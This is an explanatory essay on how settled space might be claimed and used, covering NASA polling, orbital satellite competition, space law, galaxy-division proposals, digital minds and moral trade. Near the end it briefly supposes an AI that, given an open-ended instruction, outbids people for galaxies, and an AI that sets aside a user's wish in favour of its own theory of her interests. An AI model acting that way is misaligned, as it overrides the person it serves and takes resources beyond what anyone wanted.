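Governments spend more on prestige and exploration than on protecting the Earth from asteroids. Universe Today reported in 2023 that NASA had more than $5.4 billion that year for its Artemis programme to return astronauts to the Moon, and $138 million for asteroid protection, about a fortieth as much.

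The American public would rank these in the opposite order. *Americans' Views of Space* (Kennedy and Tyson, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 10,329 adults how much priority NASA should give to nine goals, seven of which are shown here.

| Goal for NASA | Share calling it a top priority |
|---|---|
| Monitoring asteroids that could hit the Earth | 60 per cent |
| Monitoring the Earth's climate | 50 per cent |
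| Basic research on space | 40 per cent |
| Finding materials for use on Earth | 29 per cent |
| Searching for life and habitable planets | 16 per cent |
| Sending astronauts to the Moon | 12 per cent |
| Sending astronauts to Mars | 11 per cent |

Safety ranks first, material resources rank in the middle, and journeys that might lead to settlement rank at the bottom. Only about a third of respondents expected anyone to build colonies on other planets within 50 years.

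Rivalry seems to matter more to people than any particular destination. In the same survey, 69 per cent called it essential for the United States to remain a world leader in space. Ipsos (2026) polled 1,021 American adults in April, just after four astronauts set off around the Moon on Artemis II. After a reminder that China and Russia planned to establish a presence on the Moon, 59 per cent called a long-term American presence there strategically important. Only 32 per cent called landing astronauts on the Moon very or extremely important, and 23 per cent said the same of Mars. These questions used different scales, and Ipsos didn't also ask about a lunar presence without the reminder, so the poll can't show how much the reminder changed people's answers.

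Support also depends on whether people think about the price. In the Ipsos poll, 62 per cent said the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs. YouGov's *The 2026 Moon Flyby* (2026) surveyed 1,098 adult citizens a week later. YouGov's *This poll is over the moon* reports that 48 per cent of them considered space missions a good use of taxpayers' money and 30 per cent did not. Edwards-Levy's *Would you go to the moon?*, a CNN review of nearly 80 years of polls, cites a 2003 survey in which support for a new programme to send astronauts to the Moon was 22 percentage points lower when the question mentioned spending billions of dollars.

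Companies are already competing for places in orbit. When SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026, Elon Musk announced plans for 100,000 satellites and for data centres in space, according to Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026). SpaceX had earlier applied to the US communications regulator for permission to launch a million satellites. Agent Phenomenology, a digest of technology news, reports that Amazon called this application speculative and unrealistic. SpaceX responded by asking the regulator to apply the same arguments to a rival application from Blue Origin. That project may not operate at scale until the 2030s, but an early application helps secure its place.

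In March 2026, Amazon had 212 satellites in orbit and needed 1,600 by July to meet the terms of its licence, so it asked for more time. Deadlines like this stop companies from claiming orbits they will never use. They also encourage companies to launch sooner than they otherwise would, and a similar rule for claims to stars would probably do the same.

Chinese companies have also announced orbital data centres, but the research firm Gartner has dismissed the idea as "peak insanity". The data centres are meant to get more power for computing, so they are a small early case of expansion for resources.

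### Why present spending is a poor guide to cosmic demand

Current budgets show what people want while launches are expensive and many problems on Earth remain unsolved. According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, the price of sending a kilogram into space fell from about $50,000 on the Space Shuttle to less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, and SpaceX is aiming for about $10. Someone who would not pay a dollar in tax for a Mars colony might still claim a thousand stars if AI did all the work and they never noticed the expense.

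Americans with ordinary lifespans answered the surveys, which covered how NASA should use a limited budget, not what people would want after a million years. Governments also don't simply follow public opinion. Dreier (2018), writing for the Planetary Society, noted that NASA's budget was almost the reverse of the public's priorities and that polls had little influence on it.

The order of priorities may be more informative than the amounts. It suggests that people would pay for protection before distant territory, which fits the case for backups and nearby sensors. But that order might not last. Forethought argues that people agree about health and wealth partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, their remaining aims could be very different.

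### The law on claiming space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main international law on territorial claims in space. Article II prohibits countries from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body, whether by claiming sovereignty, by occupying it or in any other way. The treaty also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The Outer Space Treaty does not clearly specify whether someone can own material they have removed from a celestial body. A 2015 American law lets citizens own and sell what they extract from asteroids and other bodies, without claiming United States sovereignty over those bodies. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Under the Artemis Accords, non-binding principles that the United States introduced in 2020, extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation. The accords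 also provide for "safety zones", areas around an operation where others should coordinate their activities to avoid interference. More than 50 countries have signed, but China and Russia have not.

These rules were written with small mines in mind. Under the American interpretation, a company could take Mercury apart and own every piece without claiming the planet. A safety zone around a swarm of solar collectors could cover much of the inner Solar System. Governments can also leave the Outer Space Treaty with a year's notice, so it would restrain a country in a race only as long as that country chose to stay in it.

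Forethought notes that nobody has settled which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* suggests either getting countries to agree that private grabs for these resources are clearly illegal, or designing a better system before the resources become valuable. *How to Make the Future Better* says new laws could allow travel beyond the Solar System only with international agreement, or only for science. Such clauses might meet little resistance now, since few governments expect anyone to travel that far soon. Other restrictions could take effect automatically, for example once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of the Earth's.

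### Proposals for dividing distant galaxies

More ambitious proposals would give everyone a share. Dividing the 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe equally among 8.2 billion people would give each person about 2.4. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario's supplement on space discusses how to distribute galaxies, including what kind of auction to use.

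Some people doubt that property rights would survive long enough for any of this to matter. Lermen (2026, *On owning galaxies*) thinks that expecting shares in an AI company to buy galaxies one day shows a lack of imagination. According to a reply, the outcome is indeed uncertain, but AI may well keep following its developers' specifications, which need not require it to redistribute all wealth. Property would then last as long as whoever controlled the AI wanted it to.

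The July 2026 critique *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that the scenario lets people sell their claims. It compares this with Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, leaving a few owners in control. It also warns that if people expect to keep whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they will take reckless risks to get more beforehand. A fixed equal share would weaken that incentive, because nobody could increase their share by getting ahead of others.

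According to the critique, 1,000 galaxies could support a life about 1,000 times as long as one galaxy could. The extra galaxies are unlikely to matter for survival alone. A person using 10,000 watts would need the hydrogen of only about four Suns to live until protons might decay, and a single galaxy contains billions of times that much. More galaxies would make a difference if someone wanted a much larger mind or many copies of themselves, or if matter lasted far longer.

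It also proposes allocating only the space within 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell for a later decision. *AI 2040* considers a similar plan, which would distribute a tenth of all resources now, another tenth in a century and another in a millennium. Only about 3,000 galaxies would move out of reach in that millennium, but someone would have to stop early launches in the meantime. A commenter pointed out that people could copy themselves to get more shares in later rounds, and the critique's author replied that all copies of a person could count as one.

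Whether people can sell their claims could decide how much of the universe they settle. If they can, those with little use for distant galaxies will sell to collectors and others who want as much as possible, and nearly everything within reach may eventually have an owner who wants to use it. If nobody can sell, a large part could stay empty. According to the critique, almost everyone would find some use for their share, even if only to mine it and send the output home. But matter can be sent home from at most an eighth of the volume that probes can reach, so most owners would have to move to their galaxies, send copies of themselves, or find some reason to care about a place they could never receive anything from.

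## What the settled universe would be used for

Most reasons for claiming a star don't determine what its owner would do with it. A collector may want only the deed, and someone who hopes to live for a trillion years may want only the hydrogen, so neither needs anyone new to live there. On the total view, however, new lives are the main reason to settle the star.

### Six uses for a star

By Bostrom's figures, the energy from one star could run 10²⁵ simulated minds. Someone who holds the total view would want about that many new people around nearly every star, or some other kind of mind if it got more well-being from the same energy. Living principals would mostly want to use the stars for other things.

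| Use | Who pays for it | Other minds around each star |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched reserve | Nature lovers, collectors, and owners who want to decide later | None |
| Stored fuel | People who want to live as long as possible | None |
| Computing for the owner's own mind | People who want richer experiences or better advice | Anywhere from none to 10²⁵ |
| Defences | People who fear aliens or each other | Probably few |
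| Monuments | People who want status or remembrance | None, unless the owner wants an audience |
| Copies | People who value a copy's life as their own | Up to 10²⁵, all versions of people alive now |

A reserve, a region its owner chooses to leave empty, takes the least effort, because the owner needs only sensors and some way to keep others out. Its stars would be like the suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" with which Bostrom begins his account of astronomical waste. They go on burning, so a reserve doesn't save much energy for later.

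Stored fuel is used to lengthen lives that have already begun. If 8.2 billion people lived on the Sun's hydrogen for 10²³ years, the population would still be 8.2 billion at the end.

Computing for an owner's own mind is harder to classify. Forethought expects that advanced AI will let each person run billions of simulations of how their values would develop over millions of years of thought. If each simulation took as much computing as one brain, a billion of them would need about a millionth of a person's share of the Sun. If everyone did this, there would be 8 × 10¹⁸ simulations, even though nobody had set out to create new lives. It is unclear whether they would be other minds or just the owner thinking, which is the same puzzle as whether a copy of a person is the original person.

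Defences use a great deal of energy but not necessarily much thought, since one AI might be able to aim a very large laser. Monuments need even less thought. Forethought gives the example of galaxy-sized art installations, which someone might build to have more than a rival. But someone who preferred admirers to monuments might create trillions of admirers, and the rival might respond by creating more.

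Only copies would reliably fill space about as densely as is best on the total view. But the owner would choose how the copies lived, and might choose differently from someone who wanted only to maximize total well-being.

### Minds made as tools

AI systems would do the work that all six uses involve, and some of these systems might be able to enjoy themselves or suffer. If only living people's interests count, the number of such minds depends on how useful they are.

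Suppose someone's well-being is

u = ln x + 0.01 × ln n,

where x is the energy they use for themselves and n is the number of tool minds working for them. If x is measured in units of the energy that one tool mind needs, the best plan is to run one tool mind for every 100 units of energy the person uses themselves, however rich they are. With the Sun's energy shared equally, there would be about 10²³ tool minds, or 12 trillion for each living person. That is as many minds as the biological humans that Bostrom thought his whole supercluster could hold. But if nobody had any use for more than 1,000 assistants, there would be only 8 trillion in total. A few very large AI systems might also do the same work as trillions of small ones.

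An AI that gave no weight to these minds would look after their welfare only when doing so raised output. For example, suppose a tool mind works better if it rests for a tenth of the time. If the rest raises its output per working hour by 15 per cent, total output rises by 3.5 per cent (0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035), and the owner gains by allowing it. But if hourly output rises by only 5 per cent, total output falls, and the mind gets no rest unless somebody cares about it.

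Forethought warns that self-interested people could create lives of little value, or even bad lives, if they gained from doing so, and gives digital servants as an example. Designers might make servants that never complained and truly enjoyed serving, which could still be wrong. Forethought points out that much past moral progress came from mistreated groups protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. A mind designed never to complain would be in much the same position.

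Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* suggests that processes inside very large computers could resemble the brain's pain programs closely enough to count as suffering. The computers' owners might run these processes anyway because they cared more about profit and power than about the suffering. The paper's author guesses that there is about a 70 per cent chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevented, even with humans or their descendants in control. Someone could accept that and still think settlement worthwhile, because the guess leaves out happiness. If the number of minds grew a trillionfold, total suffering would probably rise even if nearly all of them had good lives.

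Decent treatment might also take very little energy. In the example above, tool minds use about 1 per cent of an owner's energy. If treating them well took 1 per cent more energy for each mind, it would use a ten-thousandth of the owner's energy. On the logarithmic curve, that is a loss of 0.0001 units out of a gain of 30.6. An owner who cared even slightly would accept this loss if they knew which minds could suffer and what those minds needed, but at present nobody knows how to find out.

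### What a small share could do

The same arithmetic applies to creating happy lives for their own sake. A millionth of a person's share of the Sun could run about a billion simulated people. If every living person gave up that much, their donations would support about 10¹⁹ new people, and each donor would lose a millionth of a unit of well-being.

Minds built to feel pleasure might do even better. "Hedonium" means resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and EA Forum's *Hedonium* traces the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman. If hedonium produced 1,000 times as much pleasure per joule as ordinary minds, a thousandth of all energy spent on it would produce about as much pleasure as the rest. A world that served living people almost exclusively could then still contain enormous well-being, as long as a few of them diverted a small share of its energy to hedonium.

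But a small share could do great harm in the same way. According to Knutsson (2017), Shulman argued that a joule could produce as much pain as pleasure if the hardware were designed for it. Knutsson doubts that the comparison means anything, because nobody has said what a unit of either would be. He compares it to asking whether a joule produces more fear or more pride. One proposed unit is the smallest difference in pleasure that someone can notice. A machine built to produce as many of these units as possible might reach a huge total without feeling anything most people would call great pleasure. The figure of 1,000 is therefore only an illustration, and the case for a small share is more secure if the share supports ordinary good lives.

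A race for territory would not rule out creating good lives later. At the storage density that Armstrong and Sandberg cite for diamond, a gigabyte of instructions would weigh less than a trillionth of a gram. So even senders who wanted the fastest possible probes could include instructions to start creating good lives once the race was over, if they could trust the probes to follow them.

Someone who holds the total view would welcome 10¹⁹ happy people but would still regard the other 99.9999 per cent of the Sun's energy as mostly wasted. People would use a large part of the resources within reach only if they spent most of their wealth on creating new populations.

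### Would spare resources go to other people?

In August 2025, Forethought set out the best reason to think the settled universe might be used mostly for altruistic ends. Most people want some things for themselves and some for others. The returns to spending on themselves usually diminish faster, so as they get richer, another unit of resources eventually does more for their altruistic wants. From then on, nearly all their extra resources go to altruism, even if they care about it very little.

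The earlier example of a person who spent 99.995 per cent of their share of the Sun on shrines shows how strong this effect could be. If that person's faint, linear desire had been for strangers to be happy rather than for shrines, the energy would have gone to the strangers. However, Forethought doubts that the desires that level off most slowly will be altruistic.

Billionaires today give away only about 6 per cent of what their wealth could earn. The proportion people give correlates very little with how rich they are, and within rich countries the correlation may even be negative. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that much greater wealth would not make people much more generous, especially if technology also created more things for them to buy for themselves.

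If people devoted even 6 per cent of the Sun's energy to new lives, it would support 6 × 10²³ of them. But most giving today helps people who already exist. Once all 8.2 billion had more than they could use, someone whose altruism covered only existing people would have hardly anyone left to help. They might turn to animals, religion or wild nature. They would create new people only if they thought it good that new people exist.

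Altruists might instead end up with more of the wealth, because people who want to help future generations have a reason to save more. If they started with 1 per cent of all wealth and their share grew 2 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, they would own half after about 230 years. Forethought notes that people who are patient for selfish or misguided reasons would benefit too, and that the main decisions about space might come too soon for slow growth to matter.

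### Trading nearby stars for distant galaxies

Altruists might not need to be rich or numerous to get territory that nobody else wanted. Forethought compares them to a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin that bears Julius Caesar's portrait. He could buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have the money. Moral trade works the same way, with each party getting more of what it values. For example, people with ordinary wants could keep the Milky Way, while those who want large populations took the other galaxies.

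Suppose one living person in 1,000 holds the total view, and everyone starts with an equal share of the Sun and of all the galaxies within reach. This minority offers everyone else 99 per cent of its sunlight in exchange for their claims outside the Milky Way. Each of the others would get about 0.1 per cent more sunlight, worth 0.001 units on the logarithmic curve. That gain is small, but at a discount rate of 1 per cent, a galaxy that takes millions of years to reach is worth far less. By Ord's count of stars and Bostrom's figure for minds, the minority could then create between 10⁴⁶ and 10⁴⁸ people at a time. Its members would get nearly everything they want under the total view, although the other 99.9 per cent of living people had no interest in it.

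The price would rise if anyone else wanted distant galaxies. Forethought guesses that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wants never level off as among people in general. If one person in 100 were an altruist, altruists would be about one in ten of the serious bidders. They might get about a tenth of the distant galaxies, and collectors or people who wanted copies of themselves would get most of the rest.

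People who wanted large populations would do better to bargain before others became very rich. People who are still short of things they need may settle for having those wants met and give up the rest. Once they are very rich, only their linear wants are left, and Forethought expects those to be much harder to satisfy.

Trade also requires owners to be able to sell. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* proposes banning sales, along with indirect transfers such as thousand-year leases. It concedes that this would block trades that benefit both sides, but argues that the law already stops people from selling their organs or themselves into slavery. That argument is most convincing for the resources a person lives on, and much weaker for a galaxy too far away for its owner to ever receive anything from it. A ban that covered only nearby resources would protect people's own futures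 and still allow most of this trade.

### *Stratified Utopia*

*Stratified Utopia*, an essay from October 2025, extends the idea to a series of shells around the Earth. The innermost shell would look like the present world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out, people would live for centuries, redesign their bodies or move into simulations. The shells beyond those would hold minds that no longer resembled human ones. In the outermost shell, matter would be arranged in whatever way best served people's most abstract values, even if nothing there was conscious.

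A calculation in the essay shows why both sides might agree. The first side values all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1, and the second values them the opposite way round. If they split everything equally, each gets 50.5 points, but if the first takes everything nearby and the second takes everything distant, each gets 100.

The author thinks this future has only about a 5 per cent chance, based on four rough guesses:

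- a 75 per cent chance that resources go to whoever values them most
- a 50 per cent chance that ordinary and more exotic values have comparable influence
- a 45 per cent chance that they still want different resources when the division takes place
- a 30 per cent chance that the division lasts.

Multiplying these gives 5 per cent, but they are probably not independent. A civilisation that could organise the division would also be more likely to make it last, so 5 per cent may be too low.

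The essay also considers dividing time instead of space, with ordinary life everywhere for the first million years and something stranger afterwards. The author prefers dividing space because nobody then has to give up their home after a million years. Living people who expected to survive that long would probably agree, since dividing time would make them give up their own homes.

One reader objected that *Stratified Utopia* starts from an attractive future and then looks for reasons to expect it, and the author conceded this was fair. The reader also thought a war over values would more likely end with the winner taking everything. Some people's ideals are also incompatible. Someone who thinks wild nature is full of suffering may want to abolish it, while someone else may regard a world managed entirely by AI as torture. The author replied that people who worry most about wild animals usually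 care about suffering on a large scale, so they would mainly want distant resources. But the author had no answer for rival claims to a single place, such as Jerusalem's Temple Mount.

Another reader asked whether people who wanted to live forever or have mechanical bodies would have to leave the Earth. The author thought they might, unless the neighbours didn't mind. This is a serious problem for living principals, because many of those who most want longer lives will also want to stay near home. Distance is a poor way to separate different styles of life, though it works well for separating people who want a little from people who want a lot.

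More worryingly, the author also suggests that people with modest wants might give their AI an open-ended instruction, such as to make them as much money as possible. The AI would then compete for distant galaxies that its owner had no use for, and could outbid people who did want them.

### A million people and a shared good

Moral trade by location fails if everyone wants the distant galaxies for themselves. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a different kind of bargain that could still work. A moral public good is something that many people, for moral reasons, want to exist, no matter who pays for it.

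In Forethought's example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with copies of themselves or with something they all value, such as civilisations of happy people. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1 unit, a galaxy of the shared good at a thousandth of a unit, and a galaxy of someone else's copies at nothing.

If everyone acts alone, everyone chooses copies and gets 1 unit. If all of them agree to fund the shared good, there are a million galaxies of it, and each person gets

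1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 units.

Everyone is 1,000 times better off by their own standards, without anyone becoming less selfish. The bargain is worthwhile for any group of more than 1,000 people.

A second example includes ordinary comforts. Ten billion people own $100 trillion between them, and each person's well-being is

u = √x + 0.025y + 0.000000000005g,

where x is what they spend on comforts, y is what they spend on copies of themselves and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. People buy comforts until another dollar would do more good elsewhere. Acting alone, they reach that point at $400 each. If they act together, every dollar a person gives brings $10 billion to the shared good, which is worth 0.05 units to them, twice as much as another dollar of copies. They then stop at $100 of comforts and give away the rest.

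| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner of everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

However, each person would do even better if everyone else contributed and they did not. In the first example, someone who kept their galaxy for copies while the other 999,999 contributed would get about 1,001 units instead of 1,000.

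A contract that took effect only if everybody signed would remove this temptation, but one refusal would stop it from taking effect. Forethought models contracts that take effect if 90 per cent of people sign. With 100 million people who each value a dollar spent on the shared good a thousandth as much as a dollar spent on copies, the contract has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. If they value it a hundred-thousandth as much, the chance falls to 0.001 per cent, although each signer would give up $1 and get $900 worth of the shared good in return. People might also alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to pay for it. Forethought therefore thinks taxes are the most promising solution.

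The bargain also depends on what people want. Some may spend a fixed proportion of their wealth on moral causes, however much good each dollar does, so acting together would not make them give more. Forethought thinks people today behave rather like this, since they rarely give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective.

The shared good need not involve new people. A majority might prefer to leave most of space as a nature reserve, or to punish wrongdoers excessively. People might also bargain in smaller groups. If someone values benefits to their own nation 100 times as much as benefits to everyone, a bargain with a billion fellow citizens can offer them ten times as much as a bargain with all ten billion people. Living people could therefore agree to use space for an enormous population, a nature reserve or national monuments.

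### What could prevent these bargains

Concentrated power makes both kinds of bargain less likely. If one person in 1,000 holds the total view, a ruling group of ten has only a 1 per cent chance of including any of them, while a group of 10,000 almost certainly would. A single ruler also has nobody else to contribute to a moral public good. However, a ruler whose selfish wants were fully satisfied might spend more on shared goods than billions of people with unmet wants. Forethought found that spreading power out was usually better if people could coordinate, but could be worse otherwise.

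Forethought describes one way around this that might persuade even a dictator. The universe may contain huge numbers of people who reason in similar ways but can never contact each other. On one theory of rational choice, someone who funds a shared good should treat their own choice as evidence that many of the others are doing the same. Funding it could then look worthwhile without any contract or tax. This would work only for people who accepted the theory, and probably few would trust it enough to commit a galaxy's resources.

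Threats could spoil a bargain or make its results harmful. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If she carries out the threat, the outcome may be worse than if she and Bob had never met. If suffering counts ten times as heavily as happiness, using even 1 per cent of resources to carry out threats would cancel about a tenth of the good the rest could do. People with strong moral views might refuse to make threats and lose most of their resources to people who did.

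Linear selfish wants leave less room for trade, because two people who each want as many galaxies as possible have little to offer each other unless they also share some moral aim. People with similar moral aims can have the same problem. Forethought gives the example of two people who both value worship but believe in different gods. Followers of the total view might likewise disagree about which experiences are best or what kind of mind should have them, and each could regard most of the other's galaxies as wasted.

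Owners might also leave their territory idle because they couldn't sell it, because they expected a better offer, or because a majority had banned uses it disliked. *On owning galaxies* predicts that property rights will collapse, which would make a deed to a galaxy worthless to a buyer. Waiting does little damage by itself, since only about three galaxies a year move out of reach, but the loss would be enormous if temporary reserves became permanent.

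Finally, the AI could keep people from using space as they wish. Suppose a woman asks her AI to fill a distant galaxy with happy strangers whom she will never hear from. An AI that followed her instructions would do it, but one that served only her interests would first need a theory of what those interests were. If they consisted only of her own experiences, the project would do almost nothing for her, and the AI might use the galaxy to make her slightly safer or leave it empty. If having her wishes come true also made her better off, the AI should go ahead. As Forethought points out, these theories of well-being mostly agree about ordinary goods such as health, so an AI's designers could choose between them without noticing that they had also decided what would happen to the galaxy.
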